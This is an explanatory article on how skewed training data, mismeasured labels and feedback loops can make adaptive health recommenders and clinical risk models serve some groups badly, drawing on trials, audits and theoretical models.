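# Dataset bias and feedback loops in adaptive health recommender systems

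## How adaptive health advice learns, and where a feedback loop can form

A health recommender system is software that selects health advice, content or actions for a particular person, such as a breathing exercise before bed or a reminder to walk. *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity* (Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues, 2025) lists the data these systems use: personal details such as age and income, medical history, context such as weather and location, and a log of what the person has searched for, liked or rated. A system is adaptive if its advice changes as it collects data from its users. The advice may change continuously or through periodic retraining, which means fitting the model again on data that include what the system has recorded since its release.

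In a feedback loop, a system's outputs alter the data that it or a successor later learns from. Health advice can create such a loop because it changes what people do, and their behavior becomes part of the next round of data. A system with poor data about a group could advise that group badly, and its next version could then learn from the results.

The starting data can be poor in two main ways. Representation bias is error caused by having little or no training data from some groups. Label bias is error caused by a recorded target that measures the true one less well for some groups. For example, a model that uses medical spending to measure illness will underestimate how sick people are when they cannot afford care. Bias amplification means that a group difference or skew grows from one round of training to the next, beyond its size in the original data, rather than merely persisting.

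### Three systems in use

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called PEARL, in which an algorithm picked exercise messages for users of Fitbit, Google's activity tracker. The algorithm chose messages for 3,403 of the 13,463 people enrolled. The rest received random messages, messages based on an entry survey, or no messages. Earlier trials of the same idea, including DIAMANTE, had tens to hundreds of participants.

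Hospitals use models that predict risk to guide care. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts clinicians when the score exceeds the hospital's chosen threshold. In August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using version 2, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians still decide on treatment, so the model is a recommender only in a loose sense. But such models are easier to study than most wellness apps, because hospitals keep detailed records of what happens next. Version 1 had fixed coefficients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Hospitals can tune version 2 on their own past records,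 so it adapts in slow steps.

Chat assistants adapt differently. Google began a worldwide release of its Health Coach on 19 May 2026. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes a design in which one component handles the conversation, another fetches and analyses sleep and workout data, and a third drafts a fitness plan and revises it as the person progresses. The advice can change daily because new data enter the model's input, while the model itself stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company does not train its foundation models on connected medical records. A feedback loop can still form through the developers. Google (2026) says feedback from more than 500,000 preview users helped shape the coach, and people who gave up on the preview early probably had less influence on it.

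### One turn of the cycle

PEARL is a fairly simple example of the whole cycle. When participants joined, they answered questions about themselves and what kept them from exercising, and shared 30 days of step counts. From then on, the app also recorded their daily steps, app use and ratings of past messages.

The algorithm had 12 possible actions: six message themes, such as planning or social opportunity, each sent in the morning or the afternoon. For each action a model estimated the reward, which Lee and colleagues defined as

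r = (y − y₀) / y₀

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and y₀ is the same person's average before the trial, for the same time slot and type of day. Someone who usually walks 5,000 steps and now walks 5,500 yields a reward of 0.10.

Each night the software computed the 12 estimates and chose either the action with the highest estimate or one at random. The random choices, called exploration, let the system learn about options it does not currently rate best. It is unclear how much PEARL explored, because the published rule implies a random choice on 70 or 80 percent of days, while the accompanying comment implies 20 or 30 percent.

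The participant then walked more, ignored the message, or didn't wear the tracker. The app recorded the step count in each case. Once a week, the system refitted the model on all the data collected so far from the adaptive group and checked the new version on held-out data before using it.

The refit used importance sampling, which weights each recorded reward by the probability that the new policy would send that message, divided by the probability that the old policy had of sending it. Without this weighting, the messages that the old policy sent most often would dominate the evidence simply because there were more records of them. Reweighting messages cannot correct for the shortage of men in the data, though. Of the 1,993 participants in the adaptive group whose steps Lee and colleagues analysed, 87 percent were women.

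A toothbrushing app called Oralytics ran a similar cycle on far less data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, enrolled 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics and gave them toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, and every Sunday it updated one model shared by all participants. The researchers expected people to respond differently from one another, but they pooled the data because 140 decisions per person is little to learn from. About five people joined every two weeks, so the early recruits' brushing helped to determine which prompts later recruits got. Pooling is sensible in a small trial, but it could also lead the algorithm to give a minority of patients advice based on how the majority behaves.

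### Counting a model's errors

Whether advice is worse for some group depends on the measure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from a test of version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston. The counts are useful because clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not have changed treatment or diagnosis. The figures in the "no sepsis" column below are calculated from the published specificity of 87.6 percent, which is the share of stays without sepsis that the model did not flag.

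| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 25 or more) | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
| Not flagged | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The model flagged 3,830 of the 30,902 patients without sepsis, a false positive rate of 12.4 percent. The rate was 0.8 percent in patients under 34 and 32.2 percent in those over 69. Sepsis was also ten times as common in the older group, so the gap alone does not prove a defect.

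AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the Epic model's was 0.86. That figure was calculated from one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated predictions hour by hour through the stay, as a clinician would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62.

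AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so doubling every score would not change it. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 should fall ill. The Epic score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25 percent risk. In the table, 14.5 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. If it assigns everyone a 20 percent risk when the true risk is 30 percent in one half of the population and 10 percent in the other, it predicts the correct total number of cases but the wrong risk for each half.

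### Five ways back into the data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the process that the system's decision changes. They checked the scheme against 24 earlier papers and illustrated it by simulating a recommender with a single item and 1,000 users in two groups. Most of the health examples here are hypothetical applications of their scheme.

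A sampling loop changes which users the system learns from. Suppose an exercise app sends older users messages suited to younger ones. Some of the older users stop using it, so the next training set includes fewer of them, which leads to representation bias. In the simulation, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group shrank from 504 members to 89. The groups had started almost equal in size, so the loop itself created the imbalance. The assumption about when users leave was harsh, since few real users quit the first time an app recommends nothing.

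In an individual loop, the system's advice changes the person. If an app offers strength training only to people it rates as keen, those people get stronger and the others do not. Later data record this gap accurately, but earlier advice partly caused it. Pagan and colleagues class this as historical bias, meaning a real inequality that the data faithfully reproduce.

The feature loop changes what the system records about a person, whether or not the person has changed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medications and procedures among the inputs of the Epic model, so an alert that leads a doctor to order a drug can alter the next score before the patient's condition changes. This can cause measurement bias, in which the recorded values match the real ones less closely for some groups. (Label bias is measurement bias in the target.) Yet in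 the simulation this was the helpful loop, because new clicks gradually corrected data that had at first understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In an outcome loop, the decision changes the event the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives two hospital examples. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which looks correct because it brought about the outcome it forecast. A high predicted risk of readmission may instead prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The prediction then looks wrong because the care prevented the readmission, which makes it self-defeating. Retraining on such records could teach a model that patients who did well because of extra care never needed it. The danger here is also measurement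 bias, because the recorded outcome mixes the patient's risk with the effect of the response to the prediction.

Sepsis alerts can create a subtler feedback loop. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a case only if clinicians took a body-fluid culture and gave antibiotics, alongside signs of organ dysfunction. An alert can prompt both orders, and so help produce the label that is then used to judge the alert correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, and that all four health systems had already been running version 1 alerts. The stable rates are decent evidence against a large overall shift, though a rise in one group could have cancelled a fall in another. The earlier alerts make a new effect from the switch less likely, but they also influenced any tuning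 records from those years.

Finally, in the loop that Pagan and colleagues call the ML model loop, the decision determines which labelled examples reach the training set. PEARL recorded a person's response only to the message it sent, not to the 11 alternatives. A clinic that offers a diagnostic test only to patients whom a model flags will have the same gap, because the others get no test result and the next model either omits them or treats them as healthy. This is again representation bias. In the simulation, the prediction error soon vanished for the group that received most of the recommendations, but persisted for the other group until occasional chance recommendations supplied the missing data, a process that deliberate exploration speeds up.

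Several feedback loops can run at once, and people can deliberately influence them. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up. Distinguishing the loops matters because they need different fixes. Recruiting more older users may offset a sampling loop, for example, but it won't correct for a diagnosis that an alert helped to generate.

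### Skewed data, wrong advice, worsening advice

Skewed data do not necessarily make health software's advice wrong for some people, and when the advice is wrong, a feedback loop does not necessarily make it worse. Discussions of bias in health software often fail to separate these claims.

Showing that a dataset is skewed requires comparing the people in it with the people who will receive the advice. PEARL's participants were mostly women, but that alone does not show whether its messages served men badly. If men and women respond alike, a mostly female training set does men little harm. Only results broken down by sex would settle the question, and Lee and colleagues call for further analysis of how the effect varies with participants' characteristics.

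Showing that advice is wrong for a group also requires a reliable measure of the outcome. Wong and colleagues compared the Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no differences beyond those expected from the groups' differing sepsis rates. This is only partly reassuring, because their definition of sepsis excludes anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in some group, the comparison would not count those missed cases as sepsis either.

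The wellbeing app Foundations recommends activities based on how many clicks they get at a given time of day. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* (Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2022) warns that if a younger majority always rejects activities that would help older users, the older users get less relevant suggestions. The developer does not collect the age or gender of everyday users, so it cannot easily tell whose clicks trained the system. In a trial with London students, women clicked on 5.3 percent of recommendations and other participants on 3.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 18 comparisons. Clicks are also weak evidence of benefit. Because the study examined only one version of the app, it cannot show whether retraining would widen the gap.

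To show that a loop makes matters worse, researchers need at least two rounds of training and some idea of what would have happened without the loop. A gap that grows over the years is not enough, because the model may not have caused it. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in data that a model causes from shifts that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. The two can look identical in a single set of records. The cleanest comparison is to retrain one copy of a model on data its own outputs have influenced and another on data they have not, which is easy to do in a simulation but hard in a working clinic.

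## Audits of the training data: who is missing and what the labels measure

Checking whether data start out skewed is easier than tracing a feedback loop, because it requires only one set of records. An auditor examines who is in the records and whether the recorded target matches what the advice should improve.

### Who is in the wearable data

Activity trackers supply much of the data behind exercise advice, and the people who buy them are not typical. All of Us, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health, lets volunteers share records from a Fitbit they already own. Those who did were a narrow group, so the program also gave free Fitbits to participants it invited. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups. The age and income rows below combine several of the paper's categories.

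| | Shared data from own Fitbit | Received a free Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

Race does not explain the gap in steps, and age does not fully explain it. White tracker owners took a median of 6,898 steps a day, while White recipients of free trackers took 5,413. Among people aged 55 to 64, the medians were 7,140 for owners and 5,480 for recipients. Owning a tracker seems to go with being active even among people of the same race or age, so reweighting the owners' records to match the country's racial mix would not make up for the less active people missing from them. Some of the gap may come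 from a difference in dates, because owners could donate records from years before the free trackers arrived in 2021.

A recommender that learned only from fitness tracker owners would learn mostly from people who already walk a fair amount. PEARL recruited Fitbit users and compared them with their own past averages, but that adjustment cannot show whether less active people respond to the same messages.

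People who own a device also don't always wear it. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) treats differences in wear time between populations as a source of selection bias. According to *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, even large clinical trials enrol too few Black and Hispanic patients, and then lose a disproportionate number of them at each step of evaluation or follow-up.

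There is less to audit for recommenders themselves. Figueroa and colleagues write that researchers have hardly tested health recommender systems on people who have low socioeconomic status or belong to racial or ethnic minorities. The developer of the Foundations app does not collect the details an audit would need.

### What makers of medical devices disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for medical devices it authorises, including those that use AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023. Only 31 summaries (4.5 percent) gave the demographic make-up of the people studied. Sixty reported performance separately for at least one kind of subgroup, but only one of these did so by skin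 tone.

Reporting has improved from this very low base. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 19.3 percent of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5 percent of earlier ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices, all from 2024, of which 43.5 percent had summaries that reported sex and 15.5 percent had summaries that reported race or ethnicity.

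*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) found evidence on fairness, such as subgroup results, in 12.8 percent of summaries from 2021 and 33.5 percent of those from 2025. These percentages overstate how common such evidence is, because the team first dropped 586 of its 1,105 summaries for containing no relevant evidence on fairness or any of the five other topics it studied. The 130 summaries with fairness evidence were 25 percent of those it kept, but only 12 percent of the original set.

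A maker may publish details about its dataset elsewhere, so their absence from an FDA summary does not prove that the dataset was skewed. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* describes a review of 24 devices for dementia. FDA summaries gave results from outside datasets for two of the devices, and journal articles gave them for ten. For half of the devices, the reviewers found no information about training or validation data in either source.

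Clinical trials add little information about how AI medical devices perform in different patient groups. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices on the market by December 2025 to a registered trial. Only nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Three analyzed results by race or ethnicity and none by language, although trials often excluded people who did not speak English.

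All of this evidence bears only indirectly on personal health advice. Radiology accounts for 78 percent of the devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted, and software that reads scans does not recommend exercise plans. Many wellness apps need no FDA authorisation, so even this patchy public record does not cover them.

### How skin tone can affect optical sensors

A dataset can include everyone and still contain less accurate measurements for some people. Most smartwatches measure the pulse with photoplethysmography, which involves shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. Each heartbeat sends more blood into the small vessels near the surface, where it absorbs more light, and the watch counts the resulting dips in the returning signal.

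A pulse oximeter usually compares how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs, because the ratio depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. The device converts this ratio into an oxygen level using measurements from volunteers.

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs and scatters some of the light. This can weaken the pulse signal and make it harder to separate from the noise that movement causes. It can also distort an oxygen reading if the volunteers used for calibration mostly had light skin. An oximeter that reads too high is especially dangerous, because a patient who is short of oxygen then appears fine.

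The size of the errors on consumer devices is uncertain, largely because researchers have tested few people with dark skin. Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, reviewed 186 studies that compared wearables with a reference device. Only 35 reported skin type, and 19 of those gave enough detail to estimate how many participants had each type. Across those 19, the median share of participants with the two darkest skin types was zero. The studies were also small, with a median of 30 participants. A study of that size with two or three dark-skinned participants could easily miss a real difference in accuracy between skin types.

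The reviews differ on how certain it is that skin tone affects accuracy. Schipper and colleagues call the effect largely unclear. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, an overview of earlier reviews, says that optical heart-rate sensors may be less accurate on darker skin, but only three of the reviews it covers examined race. The *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* makes the somewhat firmer claim that skin tone appears to reduce the accuracy of heart rate and rhythm detection in some devices.

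Racial bias is less in doubt for hospital pulse oximeters. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes a systematic bias in their readings, and *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* reports that this bias has led regulators to reconsider the devices.

That bias also makes wearables harder to evaluate, because many studies of their oxygen readings use a finger oximeter as the reference. If a person's true oxygen saturation is 88 percent and both devices show 91, the study records no error, although both readings are three points too high. Schipper and colleagues recommend measuring oxygen in arterial blood instead. They also recommend measuring melanin directly, because most studies classify skin by how easily it burns and tans.

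The risk depends on which sensor the system learns from. Trackers count steps with a motion sensor, so PEARL's reward should not vary with skin tone. A coaching system that sets training intensity by heart rate is at greater risk. If the watch underestimates a runner's heart rate, the system may push the runner too hard and then learn from workout data with the same error.

### When spending stands in for illness

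The best-known audit of a label concerns software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool. They had its inputs and scores, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

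The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from age, sex and a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs. It did not use race. The hospital used predicted spending as a measure of who needed help. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

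Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. In their notation, the algorithm is unbiased if

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where R is the risk score, H is a measure of the patient's actual health, and E is the average. The two sides were not equal. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements pointed the same way. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

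The algorithm looked fair when the same test used spending instead of health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. The algorithm was well calibrated for costs, but costs measured illness less well for Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other barriers, including transport, demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

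At the automatic threshold, 17.7 percent of the patients flagged were Black. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. Both figures are shares of the flagged group, not of all Black patients.

The 46.5 percent figure also relies on hindsight, because the simulation used illnesses that the algorithm would have had to predict. A more realistic test compared three new models, trained in the same way on the hospital's own data but each with a different label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

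| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but made forecasts of spending less accurate, which matters if the program's main purpose is to save money.

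Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the new label was still being tested and was planned for a later version.

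In an April 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose had the same bias. Finding a better label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the cost problem. With a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available records, the method identified the least biased of the three labels, although someone still had to propose and record the alternatives.

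Wellness apps rarely predict spending, but they also use convenient targets, such as step counts. Steps are a poor measure of activity for someone who swims or uses a wheelchair. They may also work badly for many of the people who received free Fitbits, nearly one in six of whom had serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs. If an app is trained to increase steps, it could count its advice to such people as a failure even when they have become more active.

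### Why more data does not correct a label

More data can fix a shortage of records from one group, but only if the new records come from that group. Suppose an app is estimating how many extra steps a message produces among older users, and their responses have a standard deviation of 3,000 steps. With 25 older users, the standard error of the average is 3,000/√25, or 600 steps, which is too large to detect a true effect of 300 steps reliably. With 2,500 older users, the standard error falls to 60 steps. Adding 2,500 young users instead would not help.

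A wrong label behaves differently. Let N be a person's need for care and C the spending that the records show, with

C = aN

where a is the fraction of need that turns into spending. If a is 1 in one group and 0.8 in another, two people who each have a need of 10 appear in the data as 10 and 8. A larger sample measures the 8 more precisely, but never moves it to 10. The manufacturer's dataset had about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's, and the bias was still there. Leaving race out did not prevent it either, because other inputs, such as past costs, also reflect access to care.

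Adding more inputs can make a model's forecast a worse measure of need. For example, distance from a specialist may improve a forecast of spending because people who live far away get less treatment, but it would move the forecast further from need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reexamines the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to see how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies.

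Diagnoses depend on access to care, as spending does, though they seem like a more direct measure of health. A diagnosis reaches the records only if a person sees a clinician, gets the right test and receives the right code. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have 200 cases of diabetes, of which doctors diagnose 180 in the first group and 120 in the second, where care is harder to reach. A model fitted to these records would estimate the risk at 18 percent in the first group and 12 percent in the second, when the true figure is 20 percent in both.

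If a clinic used that model to decide whom to test, the next dataset would record many of the 80 missed cases as healthy, and the error would persist. The error would grow only if the model reduced testing in that group.

*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* cites studies in which disparities in ordering hospital laboratory tests, such as lactate measurements, can carry bias into AI models. The new wearable data may have the same weakness. In the comparison by Patten and colleagues, 43.4 percent of the people who received free Fitbits reported inadequate access to health care, against 32.8 percent of the owners. Medical records linked to their step counts would therefore probably miss more illness among the recipients, whom the program recruited to make the data more representative.

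Missing diagnoses may have affected the cost study too. Its count of chronic conditions came from recorded diagnoses, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was wider than the reported 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The laboratory results are only a partial check because they cover only patients who had the tests.

### Why an audit cannot reveal a loop

Each of these audits is a snapshot, and even a series of snapshots may not follow the same system. Salih and colleagues compared summaries year by year, but each year's summaries covered different devices. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, for changing the model after release.

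The cost study shows that the choice of patients was skewed at one hospital over three years, but not whether each year's scores made the next year's data worse. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the care program on patients' health in the year they studied, because such an effect would have made their comparison of scores with illness harder to interpret.

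A feedback loop could have raised or lowered the later scores of enrolled patients. Programs like this one increase spending on primary care and help at home, which could raise those scores and keep other patients out. They also aim to prevent emergencies, which could lower the scores and free up places. The gap at the 97th percentile is compatible with both effects.

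## Theory: when a system shapes who stays and what it sees

Researchers can use a mathematical model, but not an audit, to work out what repeated retraining would do to the data. Depending on the model's assumptions, a small gap between groups can correct itself, level off, or grow until one group has almost no influence on the system. The models in this section do not cover performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it forecasts.

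### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a system that learns in rounds from its current users. In each round, training picks the model with the lowest average error across those users. Some users then leave, and more of them leave from groups that the model serves badly. For group k,

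λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from the group in round t, Rₖ is the group's average error, ν is the fraction who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. A small group contributes little to the average error, so the model with the best average may serve it badly. More of its members then leave, and the next model fits the group even less well.

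Newcomers keep the group from vanishing. If its error stays constant, its size settles at bₖ/(1 − ν), where bₖ is the number of newcomers per round and ν is the fraction of users who stay. Its share of the data can still become tiny. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and the fraction of users who left equalled the error rate. Under these conditions, a group settles at 2,000 users if its error rate is 50 percent and at 100,000 if it is 1 percent. One model could serve both groups well, but the best model for either group alone got half the cases in the other wrong. Chance gave one group slightly fewer users, training began to favor the other, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

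Whether a small imbalance grows depends on how much the groups' needs conflict and how strongly users react to errors. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a balance between K groups of equal size and equal error is unstable if

ρ > (1 − ν) / (−ν′/K)

where ν is the fraction who stay when the groups are balanced and −ν′ is how fast that fraction falls as error rises. The term ρ measures how much a small shift in the groups' shares can raise one group's error through retraining. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L contains the slope of each group's error as the model's parameters change and H is the curvature of the average error. The result holds for strongly convex measures of error, such as squared distance.

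Suppose an app must choose one setting for everyone, when half its users need −1 and half need +1, and error is the squared distance from what they need. A setting of 0 gives everyone an error of 1. At that setting, the two groups' error curves have slopes of 2 and −2 and a curvature of 2, so ρ is 4. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−R), the right-hand side is about 3.4, which is less than ρ, so the balance is unstable. In the resulting runaway, a slight surplus in one group grows by about 10 percent per round at first, and the setting eventually suits that group alone.

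If users react less strongly to error, so that the fraction who stay is 0.6 − 0.1R, the right-hand side is 10 and the surplus self-corrects, shrinking by 30 percent per round. This restores equality only because both groups supply equal numbers of newcomers. Under the same rule, a group that supplies 10 percent of newcomers plateaus at about 5.6 percent of users.

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose, distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average error with the worst average that any moderate reweighting of the users could produce. Training then minimises

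C · √E[max(error − η, 0)²] + η

Errors below the threshold η have no effect on the choice of model, and those above it count by the square of the excess. The developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they have to choose the smallest group share they want to protect, which sets C.

This sets an upper limit on the error of every group above that size. If the limit is low enough to keep users from leaving, and each group supplies enough newcomers, no group's share falls below the protected minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to check in practice. In their simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80 percent, while ordinary training lost accuracy on the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs.

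They also tested text autocomplete with paid workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Among workers retyping African-American English, the method raised the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, but it slightly lowered the share in the other group. The researchers assigned the dialects, however, and used the workers' answers to simulate who would leave.

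In health, the remedy may focus training on faulty records, because a tracker that misses half of someone's walks produces large errors, much as a neglected group does. It also cannot fix label bias, because it measures error against the recorded target. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

The assumption that people leave because of errors only partly fits wellness apps. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) note in *Personalized HeartSteps* that prompts tend to help at the time but can become a burden later, so users may abandon an app whose individual suggestions were good. Others may leave because they have reached their goal. Hospital patients can rarely opt out of a risk model. For settings where people do leave because of errors, Zhang, Tekin and Khalili (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning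 in Sequential Decision Making* that some groups can disappear from the data even when the system satisfies a commonly used fairness criterion.

### When a system finds cases only where it looks

A group can also become scarce in the data without anyone leaving, if past findings determine where the system looks next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day a police officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that color goes in. The chance that the next new ball is red is

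a·p / (a·p + b·q)

where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls, and p and q are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. A system that learned the true ratio would have p/(p + q) here. The a and b are there because the urn treats past attention as evidence of crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, and more data does not move the share towards half. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all visits eventually go to the area with 11 percent.

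Visits can take a very long time to converge on one area, though. If two areas start with equal records and chance is ignored, the one with the lower crime rate would still get 22 percent of visits after the other's records had grown a millionfold. Larger differences in crime rates speed up convergence, and so does discarding old records, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 days, visits converged on the busier of two areas, although it had only 56.7 percent of their combined crime.

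Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because the reports come in regardless of where officers go. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, and reports count as much as crimes discovered by officers, the paper's formula sends 46.4 percent of visits to the area with less crime. The correct share is 47.6 percent, so the reports reduce the runaway feedback to a small, stable error.

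Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the discovered crimes. If 90 percent of visits go to one area, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other area. PEARL's importance weights use the same idea. The correction works if discoveries reflect the true rates, but it cannot supply records from a place that nobody visits.

Screening for silent conditions, such as high blood pressure or early diabetes, fits the urn model's central assumption, because a clinic finds cases only among the people it tests. A fixed number of appointments also fits, since testing one group more means testing another less. For illnesses with obvious symptoms, patients who come in on their own correspond to residents' reports. The model assumes that reports follow the true rates, but groups with poor access to care will come in less often.

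The urn counts discoveries but not visits, which is less realistic. A clinic that finds 10 cases in 100 tests has the same 10 percent rate as one that finds 100 in 1,000. A model fitted to results per test therefore need not create a runaway feedback loop, although its estimates will be less precise for the less tested group. A model that treats all untested people as healthy lacks this protection and behaves much more like the urn.

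The urn model also has an unlimited supply of crimes, whereas a clinic can diagnose a person's diabetes only once. As undiagnosed cases in the favored group become rarer, further tests find fewer of them. A system that prioritizes groups by new cases per test would then shift attention to the other group and partly correct itself, but one that ranks groups by total past diagnoses would not.

### When a system stops trying an option

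Researchers often treat the choice of advice as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about those it chooses. A greedy algorithm always chooses the option with the highest current estimated reward, so it can settle too early on an inferior one (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*).

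Greedy algorithms correct overestimates more easily than underestimates. Suppose that for older users, strength prompts add 40 minutes of activity a week and walking prompts add 30. If early data put walking at 60, the app sends walking prompts, records smaller gains than predicted and lowers its estimate. If early data put strength at 10, the app stops sending strength prompts and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Each older user then gets 10 fewer minutes of activity a week indefinitely.

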